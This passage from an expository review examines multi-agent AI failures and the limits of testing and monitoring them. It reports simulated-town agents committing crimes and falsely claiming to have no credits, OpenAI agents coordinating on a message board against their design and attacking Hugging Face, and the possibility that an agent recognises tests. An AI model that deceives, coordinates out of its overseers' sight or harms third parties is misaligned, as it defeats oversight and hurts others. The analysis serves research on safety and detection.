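The trace-level factor also didn't help predict performance once the researchers had accounted for other measures of coordination (p = 0.658). This isn't strong evidence against the factor, because each measure has only one value per structure, and five structures give a statistical model little data for separating the measures. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) adds that the model fits the data without explaining the mechanism and doesn't separate task size from team structure.

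The effect of the task is much clearer. On financial analysis, centralised teams scored 81% higher than single agents, because their agents could examine news, company filings and operations in parallel. On a planning test set in the game Minecraft, independent teams scored 70% lower than single agents. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object, while a team divided these steps among agents that then had to keep one another informed.

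Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that once a single agent solves about 45% of tasks, adding agents tends to make results worse. The statistical support for this rule weakens when the analysis allows for similarities among results from the same test, but the rule was right for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test in the two sets added later.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) measures the spread of errors more directly. Its experimenters plant one recognisable error in the instructions of the agent that starts the work, then track the share of agents that have adopted it after each message. In their model, repeated exposure makes adoption more likely. If each neighbour that holds the error has a 30% chance of passing it on, an agent with three such neighbours has a 66% chance of adopting it (1 − 0.7³). Above a threshold, one planted error can spread rapidly through the team. Because the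 experimenters know what the error is and where it started, they can measure how far errors travel separately from how often agents make them.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reached almost complete consensus and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. If this holds generally, upgrading to larger models could make each agent more accurate but the team worse at catching the mistakes that remain.

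### Fifteen days in a simulated town

Most of these experiments are short and give agents a single task. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) instead let agents live together for 15 days in simulated towns, each with more than 40 places and 120 tools. The researchers work for Emergence AI, which built the platform. Each town had ten agents with roles such as scientist or mediator. The agents could talk, trade credits, steal, punch one another, set fire to buildings and pass laws with 70% of the vote. Agents that ran out of energy died.

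Five towns had the same rules, roles and starting conditions. In four of them, all ten agents ran on the same model:

- Claude Sonnet 4.6: all ten agents survived and committed no recorded crimes.
- Gemini 3 Flash: all ten survived, but crimes rose steadily throughout.
- Grok 4.1 Fast: violence and arson spread quickly, and every agent was dead within four days.
- GPT-5-mini: the agents committed few crimes but didn't organise themselves, and all of them died.

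The fifth town mixed the four models and ended with three survivors. The headline of Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, called Claude the safest and reported that Grok had committed 180 crimes, but Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about which model is better.

They have good reason for this caution. They ran each town "several times", without giving the number, and report one representative run of each, adding that the other runs showed the same overall pattern. If "several" means three, and the Grok town collapsed every time, the chance of collapse could still be as low as 37%, because an event with that probability happens three times in a row about 5% of the time. Forty collapses in forty runs would raise that lower limit to 93%. The ten agents in a town don't count as ten independent observations, because a single arsonist can change what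 all the others do.

The study's most interesting claim is that agents adapt to the company they keep. The table shows crimes as a share of all actions.

| Model | Town with one model | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues suggest that more law-abiding neighbours restrained the Grok agents, and that less law-abiding neighbours had the opposite effect on Claude. The evidence for an effect on Claude is three crimes, all by the same agent. The change for Gemini is smaller than the differences among the three Gemini agents in the mixed town, whose rates were 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%. The drop for Grok is large, but its rate in the single-model town is based on at most four days, while the population was dying. The researchers could test the idea by putting one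 Grok agent among nine Claude agents, then among nine Gemini agents, and running each town dozens of times.

The study is more convincing on how to count misconduct. A language model searched the logs for deception and flagged 28 cases in the mixed town, but only 12 were confirmed when the researchers compared the agents' statements with records such as credit balances. In some of the false alarms, an agent had truthfully reported someone else's theft. A count limited to punches, thefts and fires would have found no misconduct in the Claude town, which had the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases. In most of these, an agent begged for credits while falsely claiming to have none.

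### Which findings have been replicated

Collusive pricing is the best-supported finding. Fish and colleagues reproduced their own result with a newer model and in auctions, and a separate team found that firms run by language models divided up a market in a different kind of competition. Because these experiments differ from one another, they support the general finding more than any particular price level.

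Ashery and colleagues found that agents agreed on a convention with all four models tested and in populations of up to 200. The favoured letters and the size of the minority needed to overturn them varied by model, so an operator couldn't rely on either staying the same after an upgrade. They never mixed models in one population. Bansal and colleagues found a bias towards first proposals in every model they tested. The news-feed experiment is consistent with this finding, but it measured position in a list rather than the order in which offers arrived.

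Kim, Gu and colleagues tested each combination of model and structure on 20 to 100 tasks. With 20 tasks, a success rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. They also tried 13 combinations of different models on one of the tests. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 points below teams using only the stronger model, while mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher.

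The experiments also differ in how well they isolate a cause. Fish and colleagues can rewind a run and change one passage of text. Kim, Gu and colleagues keep the tools, instructions and budget the same for every structure. In the simulated towns, so much happens in 15 days that the researchers can show that the towns diverge but can only guess why. They note that the differences were visible within a week, which raises the question of whether operators could forecast trouble from early logs.

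No outside team appears to have repeated any of the five main experiments exactly. The evidence is weakest for the effects on mixed populations, although most real networks will be mixed.

### From hundreds of agents to millions

Ashery's largest population had 200 agents, while about 1,200 agents used the message board in the Hugging Face incident. A network of commercial agents could have millions, and several things may change as populations grow to that size.

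One open question is whether the threshold for overturning a convention is a share of the population or a fixed number of agents. A single committed agent, about 2% of the population, overturned a convention among 48 agents running on Llama 3. To convert a million agents, an attacker would need about 20,000 if the threshold is a share, but might need only one if it is a fixed number. The minority experiments can't settle this, because they used only populations of 24 and 48 and changed the model along with the size. Running one model with 50, 100, 200 and 400 agents would give a first answer. Crawley and Tanaka propose similar steps for finding the size at which a population of hacking agents starts to grow.

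Large populations also have more structure. In Ashery's experiment any agent could meet any other, but among a million agents most would deal with a small group of partners. Different groups could settle on different conventions, and their members could clash when they meet, like the two models that had learned opposite rules for making way for an ambulance.

Some behaviour is too rare to appear in a small group. Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in every million days of operation. Ten agents observed for 15 days would have a 0.015% chance of showing it, while a million agents would show it about once a day.

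Formulas fitted to small groups can also give absurd results for large ones. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that the number of reasoning turns a team needs grows as

2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

where n is the number of agents. This gives about 157 turns for ten agents and 400,000 for a thousand. Nobody would run a team of a thousand that way. They would split it into departments or limit who talks to whom, and the formula would no longer apply.

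A simulated group may also look stable because its members have become alike. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes how simulated people can lose their assigned differences as they interact and drift towards the model's default opinions. The usual checks for instability miss this error because it doesn't grow out of control. A researcher who scales up such a simulation learns little about a network whose agents have different owners and purposes.

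Larger populations can also give more reliable results, because chance matters less in them. In Ashery's experiment, 200 agents reached agreement in about as many rounds as smaller groups did. A finding that holds as the population doubles several times is more likely to generalise than one from a single population size, however often the researcher repeats the run.

### What a reusable testbed would need

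A testbed is a controlled environment in which real algorithms or AI agents interact and researchers measure the results. Several are already open to outsiders. Microsoft has released the code of Magentic Marketplace, and Ye's *SimWorld* is an open-source simulator in which agents cooperate and compete to deliver food. For results from such environments to be comparable, a testbed would have to fix or record at least the following:

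- The exact version of every model and its settings for randomness. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, which left Kim, Gu and colleagues with 260 combinations instead of 270. At least one reference model should be one that anyone can download and keep, like the copy of Llama 2 that Ashery and colleagues ran on their own hardware.
- The full instructions to each agent, since a few lines changed the profits in Fish and colleagues' market.
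- The five conditions that Pierucci and colleagues list, from who can address whom to the scoring rules.
- The number of runs planned, completed and discarded, with logs for all of them. Akkil and colleagues release logs only for their representative runs, so outsiders can't check that the others looked similar.
- A measure of the outcome, chosen before the first run, and a record of the environment's true state to check it against.
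- Save points, so that a researcher can rewind a run and change one thing.
- Results for comparison from a single agent with the same budget, from groups that use only one model, and from simple programs with fixed rules.

In Magentic Marketplace, agents ask the central server which actions are available, so the operators can add refunds or reviews without breaking older agents. A researcher could therefore run last year's agents in this year's market to find out whether a change in the results came from the agents or from the rules. The same interface also accepts simple rule-based programs.

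A testbed also needs to be checked against a real event, and the Hugging Face incident is a good candidate because METR had detailed records of it. Researchers could run agents through a copy of the test used in the incident, with no internet access. They could raise the share of tasks that can't be solved as intended from zero to 40%, the top of the estimated range for the original test, and count how often the agents start to organise. If agents organise just as often when every task is solvable, impossible tasks did not trigger the original behaviour.

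## Why these failures are hard to study before they occur

A test built around the Hugging Face incident starts from a failure that has already happened. Researchers also want to know how likely a failure is before anyone has seen it. That would be difficult even with a complete map of the connections and a well-validated simulation. The most basic reason is that serious failures are rare.

### How long a clean record has to be

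Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean record, a tester can rule out any value of p that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−np). That equals 0.05 when np is about 3, so

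p ≈ 3/n

A thousand clean trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the developer would need about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years.

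Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in September 2026 that its cars had covered over 270 million miles without a human driver. That is close to the first target, but the company had to put the cars into public service to accumulate those miles. The miles also come from five metropolitan areas, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, whereas the figure of 1.09 covers every kind of road.

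Critical aircraft software has to meet a very strict reliability standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a program allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. The expected wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

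A popular shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first few bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Slow programs are an exception. Butler and Finelli assumed ten decisions a second. If a program makes one decision a day, and a tester can check each decision in a tenth of a second, the testing time drops from 1.14 million years to about 16 months. The booksellers' programs were that slow. But the tester has to know whether each decision is right, and whether a price is right depends on what the rival does next.

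Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if a system has run for t hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only about 50%. A year without failure is therefore poor evidence that a system will run for the next ten years without failing.

The best remedy is to count something more common that leads to the same harm. American drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to demonstrate a rate that low. This works only if the common event and the rare one have similar causes. Minor collisions in car parks are weak evidence about deaths in high-speed crashes, and small price dips may have different causes from a market crash.

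### When the trials are not independent

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials and a system that stays the same. In a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini defends the calculation for cars but says it assumes that neither the system nor the way it is used changes.

Interacting programs break both assumptions. Suppose 1,000 pricing programs run for a year without trouble. That is 365,000 program-days, so the rule seems to limit failures to about one per 120,000 program-days. But if the failure of concern is a collapse of the whole market, researchers have only 365 market-days of observation. The upper limit is then about 0.8% a day, or about three collapses a year.

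Even that is too optimistic, because markets stay calm or volatile for months at a time, and data from a calm year don't show how the programs behave in a volatile one.

Self-driving cars can share a weakness that shows only when many of them encounter it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights failed across much of the city. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sent staff a request for confirmation. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. The cars had driven millions of miles before then with only an occasional dark signal, which had not tested how the confirmation system would handle so many requests together.

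Researchers can count each network, rather than each component, as one trial, and can deliberately sample stressed conditions. Both steps make the estimate of risk less biased but leave far fewer trials to base it on.

### More combinations than anyone can test

Suppose a marketplace admits agents built on four language models, each in three versions, and gives them five possible roles. That makes 60 kinds of agent. The number of different groups of k agents, allowing repeats, is

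(60 + k − 1)! / (k! × 59!)

| Agents in the group | Possible mixes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,830 |
| 3 | 37,820 |
| 10 | about 340 billion |

Testing every group of ten algorithms for one minute each would take about 650,000 years, even without varying who communicates with whom. Testing only the pairs is a reasonable alternative, but experience with aircraft shows that it can miss failures that arise only in larger groups.

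Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The systems on two aircraft exchange messages so that they don't send both pilots the same way. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, a system designed to replace TCAS.

With three aircraft, each pair makes its own agreement. Suppose A agrees to pass above B, B above C, and C above A. Each agreement is sound on its own, but every aircraft now has instructions to go both up and down. Normally an aircraft with conflicting messages stays level while the others fly around it. In this case all three received conflicting messages, so all three were told to stay level, and they kept closing without gaining any vertical separation. No test with two aircraft could have revealed this problem, but the developers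 already knew it could happen and were working on it.

### Searching for rare failures

Lee and colleagues found such cases with adaptive stress testing, in which an algorithm controls the random events in a simulation. Here, those events are what the pilots do when they have no instructions to follow. The algorithm earns a large bonus if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and otherwise loses points according to how far apart they stayed. It also loses points for improbable events. Over thousands of attempts, it concentrates on the choices that have scored well, and so moves towards the most likely route to a near-collision.

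The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. In a separate comparison with two aircraft, ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found no near-collisions.

The researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble, so the 18% is not an accident rate. A search that finds no failure is also inconclusive, since the failure may be impossible or the algorithm may have missed it. The method also needs a realistic estimate of how probable each event is. Lee and colleagues had a model of pilots' behaviour based on radar records from all of American airspace. Nobody has comparable records of encounters between AI agents, so a search could find failures among agents, but ranking them by likelihood would be difficult.

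Importance splitting does produce a probability. It has been in use since the 1950s, according to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015), and it breaks one very unlikely event into a series of fairly likely steps. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies it to simulated road traffic. The procedure is as follows:

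1. Choose a measure of how close a run is to failure, such as the distance between two cars, and a series of levels leading to the failure.
2. Run many simulations and discard those that don't reach the first level.
3. Replace them with copies of the runs that did, restarted from the point where they reached it, with fresh random events from then on.
4. Repeat for each level, then multiply together the fractions that got through.

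If a tenth of the runs pass each of nine levels, the estimated probability of passing all nine is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. With 1,000 runs per level, the estimate takes 9,000 runs and has an error of roughly 30% under ideal conditions. Ordinary simulation would need about 12 billion runs for the same accuracy.

Romani de Oliveira and Musiak (2018), in *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents*, warn that after several rounds of copying, the surviving simulation runs may lack diversity. The estimated probability then becomes very unreliable, and the simulation may never produce the accident.

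The copies also need fresh randomness to diverge. In Watts's threshold model of cascades, chance determines only the network and the first failure, so copies of a half-finished cascade would all end the same way. For models like this, Romani de Oliveira and Musiak, who work at Boeing, search the starting conditions instead. In their invented example, an aircraft with a faulty altimeter flies between two mountains. They divide the possible combinations of altitude error and pilot reaction time into small rectangles, find those that end in a crash, and add up their probabilities.

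A network of AI agents has plenty of randomness, and a testbed with save points would let researchers copy runs partway through. Measuring how close a run is to failure is harder. For aircraft the measure is a distance, and for a price spiral it could be the price. For a group of agents drifting towards an attack on another company, researchers would first have to work out what the early stages look like.

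### People and programs that respond to the study

The economist Robert Lucas described a different obstacle in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economists were using past data to predict the effect of new policies. Lucas's objection, now known as the Lucas critique, was that people had chosen their behaviour to suit the old policy and would choose differently under a new one, so the patterns in the data could disappear when a government relied on them.

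Suppose a regulator relied on the threshold in the simulated Flash Crash and limited each selling program to 4% of trading volume. A fund that wanted to sell at 9% could run three programs at 3% each, which would put the same pressure on the market as one program at 9%.

Testing a system can change how it behaves. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Engineers had programmed that deception, but an AI agent may notice for itself that a situation looks like a test. Forecasts can also become wrong because people act on them. If five electricity companies all shift power use to 2 a.m. because demand is predicted to be low then, demand may no longer be low.

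Researchers can partly answer Lucas's critique by letting participants adapt during the study. They could offer people prizes for making as much money as possible under a proposed rule, or train programs to do the same, and then see what the rule achieves. But a few dozen paid testers will probably miss some of the tricks that thousands of firms would find with real money at stake.

A regulator can also try the rule on part of a real market. Between 2016 and 2018, the SEC tested larger price steps on about 1,200 stocks of smaller American companies and compared them with similar stocks under the old rules. The test captured how real traders adapted. A trial like this can measure everyday effects such as trading costs, but two years is too short to show whether rare crashes become more or less frequent. Firms may also not redesign their programs for a rule that is due to expire.

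### Components that don't last

Even participants who ignored every rule and test would be hard to study, because their software changes. Suppose the agents in a network are replaced every four months. A record of 120 days without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 2.5% a day, or nine failures a year, and the count would start again with the new agents. Waymo is adapting its sixth-generation driving system to a new Hyundai model, and it is a matter of judgement how many of the 270 million miles should count as evidence of the new combination's safety.

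One way to build on evidence about an old system is to search only for cases where its replacement does worse. Lee and colleagues ran two simulations side by side, one with the newer ACAS X and one with the older TCAS, fed by the same source of random events. They rewarded the search for finding paths on which aircraft nearly collided with ACAS X but not with TCAS. From 2,700 starting positions it found 28 such paths. When the researchers swapped the two systems, it found 39 on which only the aircraft with TCAS nearly collided. Some of the 28 revealed a trade-off. ACAS X tends to warn later than TCAS, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

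An operator could run the same search on every new version of an agent. But all the aircraft in these simulations carried the same system, whereas during a changeover some would carry the new system and others the old. In a network where each firm updates on its own schedule, old and new versions would always be running together.

### Testing at full scale

Some failures appear only in networks larger than any laboratory can run. The alternative is to test in the real world, where failures may harm other people. Developers usually limit the danger by releasing a system in stages.

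*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes the staged testing of ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS directly. The team first ran two major series of flight tests in controlled airspace, in which pilots flew a small number of scripted encounters chosen to keep the aircraft safely apart at all times. A nine-month evaluation followed, under real operating conditions across the whole United States. Waymo follows a similar sequence. Its cars first drive with a specialist on board, then carry only employees, and finally take the public.

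A staged release is good at exposing faults in a component, because a program that crashes one computer in a hundred will do so among the first thousand. It is less reliable for harmful interactions. Take the invented example of a million car chargers that all start at 2 a.m., on a grid that can absorb a rise of 2 gigawatts:

| Share of chargers with the new program | Rise in demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
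| 1% | 0.07 gigawatts | No problem |
| 5% | 0.35 gigawatts | No problem |
| 25% | 1.75 gigawatts | No problem |
| 50% | 3.5 gigawatts | More than the grid can absorb |

An operator who only counted blackouts would see three successful stages and continue. By measuring the rise in demand, the operator could predict the danger from the 5% stage, since ten times as many chargers would add ten times as much demand. Such measurements don't help when a system changes abruptly, as Buldyrev's coupled networks do, because the early ones give little sign of where the jump will come.

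Someone also has to coordinate the stages, because none of the five companies can see the total. Reid and colleagues list multi-agent evaluation among the methods that still have gaps.

A staged release can create a dangerous mix of old and new software. In July 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on its eight servers over several days, but a technician missed one. According to the SEC, new orders then set off a disused function in the old software on that server. The server sent millions of unintended orders, and Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes.

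### Breaking things on purpose

Around 2010 the video company Netflix began running Chaos Monkey, a program that switched off the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers were there to respond. The practice grew into a discipline known as chaos engineering. Engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as how many customers start a film each second, and predict that it will hold steady during a particular fault. They then introduce the fault for a small share of traffic, compare that share with the rest, and stop if the measure drops.

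Injecting faults is a direct way to look for metastable failures, since the engineers supply the temporary shock and can watch whether the service recovers. But most injected faults remove or damage a component, which can be the wrong test for a network whose components all work properly. Switching off one electricity company's server would reduce the 2 a.m. surge from 7 gigawatts to 5.6. To find the danger, an engineer would have to inject something that looks harmless, such as the same forecast for all five companies.

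Netflix also owned the whole system, and its customers risked little more than an interrupted film. An exchange that deliberately disrupted live trading would put other people's money at risk. Limiting the size and length of the disturbance makes the test acceptable, but it also prevents anyone from learning how far the failure would have spread.

Sector-wide exercises avoid that risk by leaving the live system alone. NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American power grid, has held one called GridEx every two years since 2011. Utilities act out their response to simulated attacks. This helps them find out whether people know whom to call, but they learn little about how their software would interact.

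An exercise for algorithms would have firms connect copies of their live programs to a replica of an exchange, perhaps at a weekend, while the organisers introduce a large seller or delay the price data. The European Union already requires trading venues to provide environments where members can test their algorithms. A firm that tests there alone learns little about its rivals, so the exercise would be useful mainly if many firms took part at once. Firms might still send cautious versions of their programs to avoid revealing their strategies. An exercise held every two years would also miss several generations of AI agents.

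### What chaos and complexity rule out

Some obstacles would remain even with unlimited money and perfect data. Robert May, who derived the stability condition for large systems, also made a simple example of chaos famous in 1976. Let x be the size of an insect population as a fraction of its maximum, and let next year's value be

4x(1 − x)

Any error in measuring x roughly doubles each year on average. If the first measurement is off by one part in a million, the forecast is useless after about 20 years. A measurement a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about ten years, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

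Although a scientist can't predict this population exactly, they can still give a bound, a rate and a comparison between two designs. The population never exceeds its maximum. Over a long period, it spends about 20% of years above 0.9, from almost any starting point. If some change to the environment reduced the 4 in the formula to 3.2, the population would settle into alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80.

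Computational irreducibility, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram described in the 1980s, is a separate limit. The price of the fly book after 51 cycles can be found by multiplying the starting price by 1.268 to the power of 51. Some systems have no such shortcut, and the only way to find their state after a million steps is to work through every step. A network of AI agents may well be like this. To predict what the agents will do tomorrow, a researcher would have to run copies of them, which could take as long as waiting, and would need to know in advance everything that people will tell them.

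Computational irreducibility limits prediction of a system's full detail, but Israeli and Goldenfeld showed in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004) that some irreducible systems become predictable when researchers track only coarse features. Researchers have to check for each network whether the coarse features that matter for safety, such as the total demand on a grid, are predictable.

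Bounds are the most dependable of the three because they can hold no matter what the programs do. If a shopping site lets no price change by more than 5% a day, no price can rise by more than 41% in a week, since 1.05⁷ is about 1.41. The site can guarantee this without knowing anything about the sellers' programs. But the limit also stops honest sellers from responding quickly when their costs jump.

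Simulations can compare two designs more easily than they can establish a failure rate. A rate holds only while the network and its surroundings stay roughly the same, but in a comparison, errors in the simulation often affect both designs in a similar way. Lee and colleagues cite tests of two aircraft collision-avoidance systems, ACAS X and TCAS, on three sets of simulated encounters. Compared with TCAS, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% on the largest set, which had 75 million encounters, and by 20% and 54% on the other two. The size of the benefit depended heavily on which encounters the testers used, but ACAS X performed better on all three sets.

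## Detecting and stopping a failure while it is under way

Testing and modelling miss some failures, so the operator of a network also needs a way to detect and stop them. Data must reach the operator, a calculation must turn the data into a signal, a person or program must decide whether the signal justifies an alarm, and a halt must take effect. All four steps must be completed before the failure does serious harm.

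### The time budget

For a runaway loop, the available time is easy to work out. If a quantity multiplies by g in each cycle, the number of cycles between an alarm level A and a harmful level H is

log(H/A) / log(g)

The price of the fly book grew by a factor of 1.268 per cycle. If Amazon had set an alarm at $270, twice the sensible starting price, and wanted to keep the price from exceeding $1,000, it would have had about five and a half cycles to react. At one cycle a day, that is long enough for a clerk to deal with the alarm after the weekend. A more sensitive alarm helps little, because halving the alarm level adds only about three cycles, whereas making each cycle ten times longer gives the operator ten times as long to react.

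In the Flash Crash of 2010, American shares did most of their falling in four and a half minutes. Imagine a regulator watching that afternoon with trade reports that arrive 90 seconds late, a delay that some reports did reach:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Trade reports arrive | 90 seconds |
| The monitor completes a one-minute average | 60 seconds |
| An official looks at the screen and decides | 60 seconds |
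| The exchange stops trading | 5 seconds |

The halt would come after more than three and a half minutes, when most of the fall was over. The exchange's own automatic pause could be faster because the exchange already had the orders and no official had to decide.

Other failures leave plenty of time for an operator who watches the right thing. OpenAI's agents began using their shared message board on 8 July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, so any message between them was a sign of trouble, and an operator watching for messages would have had about three days to respond. An operator doesn't need statistics to detect an event that should never happen, but does need them when every program's behaviour looks normal and only the network as a whole is becoming less stable.

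### Slow recovery as a warning sign

Many systems recover from small shocks more slowly as they approach a critical threshold, an effect known as critical slowing down. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued for using it as a general warning in a 2009 review, *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*.

Suppose random shocks push a quantity, such as demand on a power grid, away from its normal level, and a fraction a of any deviation remains one minute later:

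next deviation = a × current deviation + new shock

The fraction a is also the autocorrelation, which measures how closely each minute's deviation resembles the one before. If the shocks have a variance of 1, the deviations have a variance of 1/(1 − a²).

| Fraction remaining after a minute (a) | Time for a deviation to halve | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 minute | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 minutes | 5.3 |
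| 0.99 | 69 minutes | 50 |

When *a* reaches 1, deviations no longer fade, and the system has reached its threshold. An operator could watch the autocorrelation and variance rise without a map of the network or knowledge of the programs' rules, which makes the method attractive for networks of private algorithms.

Using autocorrelation to warn of a failure requires a lot of data. Telling an autocorrelation of 0.8 from one of 0.9 with reasonable confidence takes roughly 500 observations at each level. At one observation a second, that is over eight minutes, nearly twice as long as the steep part of the Flash Crash. The method also assumes that the system drifts towards its threshold, so it would give no warning of a faulty update that reaches millions of computers at once.

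### Why past crises make the signals look better

Researchers often test warning signals on records of systems known to have collapsed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed that this can produce false successes. The prosecutor's fallacy is to treat evidence as proof of guilt because it would rarely fit an innocent person, even though several innocent people in a city of millions may fit it.

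Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept the birth and death rates fixed, so no change in conditions was pushing the population towards collapse, but 266 of the simulated populations collapsed by chance. When they examined the data from just before each collapse, they found that in many cases the variance and autocorrelation had been rising much more strongly than in identical populations that survived.

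A population that collapses by chance has to move far from its normal size quickly, through a run of bad luck. During that run, successive measurements resemble one another and lie far from the average, which raises both autocorrelation and variance. Although the population did collapse, it still had a strong tendency to recover at the time of the forecast, so a forecaster would usually have been wrong to predict collapse.

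Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a more specific model of a system approaching a threshold. It raised no false alarms in the 266 cases, but they don't claim that such models are immune to the bias. Their main remedy is to run an experiment many times and keep every run, including those in which nothing happens. Researchers could easily do this in a testbed for AI agents, but not with historical stock-market data.

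An operator also has to choose how sensitive the alarm should be. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings recommend plotting the share of real transitions a signal catches against the share of stable cases in which it gives a false alarm. They found reliable detection difficult even under favourable assumptions. The choice is harder when failures are rare. Suppose a network fails on one day in 1,000, and an alarm catches 90% of failures but also sounds on 1% of normal days. In 10,000 days the operator will get about nine true alarms and 100 false ones, and will probably start ignoring them.

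### Do markets slow down before a crash?

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, looked for these signs in 115 years of daily values of the Dow Jones index. They removed the long-term trend and studied the remaining fluctuations before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. Autocorrelation rose weakly or not at all, but variance rose strongly before all four. Four other American and European indices also showed no slowing down before their crashes.

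Larger shocks can raise the variance of the deviations without any critical slowing down. In the grid example, doubling the size of the shocks quadruples the variance but leaves *a* unchanged. Guttal and colleagues argue that stronger shocks can push a market into a crash even when it is far from a threshold. If they are right, a monitor built to detect critical slowing down would miss such crashes.

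Rising variance is not a very good alarm either. It rose strongly in sixteen periods over the 115 years. The researchers count seven of these as false alarms and match the other nine to crises, but the matching is generous. One of the nine ended in May 1927, more than two years before the crash of 1929, and another preceded a 1983 crisis in Israel. Only five of the sixteen came before one of the four major crashes. The crises came between three months and five years after the signals began, and no regulator could halt a market for five years.

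The researchers also examined data up to September 2015 and found that variability had risen strongly in the Nasdaq and German indices. They wrote that a continued rise in the markets over the following months could indicate a coming crisis, but no crash on the scale of 2008 followed in the next few years. Other researchers look for warnings in the changing connections between parts of the financial system. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* claims to have found one, but a useful test would also have to include calm periods.

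### The dispute over VPIN

A measure called VPIN seemed to offer a warning on the timescale of a flash crash. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, claimed that it had captured increasingly "toxic" order flow in the hours and days before the crash of 6 May 2010. Order flow is toxic when traders who offer to buy and sell keep losing money to better-informed ones, which may lead them to withdraw.

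VPIN divides trading into buckets of equal volume, so it updates faster when the market is busy. In the E-mini, the futures contract at the centre of the crash, a bucket held 40,000 contracts, about a fiftieth of a normal day's trading. For each bucket, the analyst estimates how many contracts were traded because somebody was eager to buy and how many because somebody was eager to sell. If the split is 30,000 to 10,000, the imbalance is 20,000 out of 40,000, or 0.5. VPIN is the average imbalance over a run of recent buckets.

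The trade data didn't show whether the buyer or the seller was the eager one, so the original version of VPIN counted every trade in a minute as buying if the price rose during that minute and as selling if it fell. In *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2011), Andersen and Bondarenko argued that this method makes VPIN rise whenever trading speeds up.

Faster trading can raise VPIN even when buyers and sellers are no less balanced than before. Suppose prices rise or fall at random each minute. If a bucket takes twenty equally busy minutes to fill, the rises and falls mostly cancel, and the average imbalance is 0.18. If trading becomes ten times faster, the bucket fills in two minutes. Half the time both minutes go the same way and the imbalance is 1. Otherwise it is 0, so the average is 0.5, almost three times as high.

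Easley and his colleagues had also reported that VPIN reached the highest level in the contract's history by 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the crash began. Andersen and Bondarenko repeated the calculation and found that the record came only after the crash. Just before the crash, VPIN stood at about 0.53, a level it had exceeded on 26 earlier days since January 2008, so an alarm set at that level would have sounded roughly once a month.

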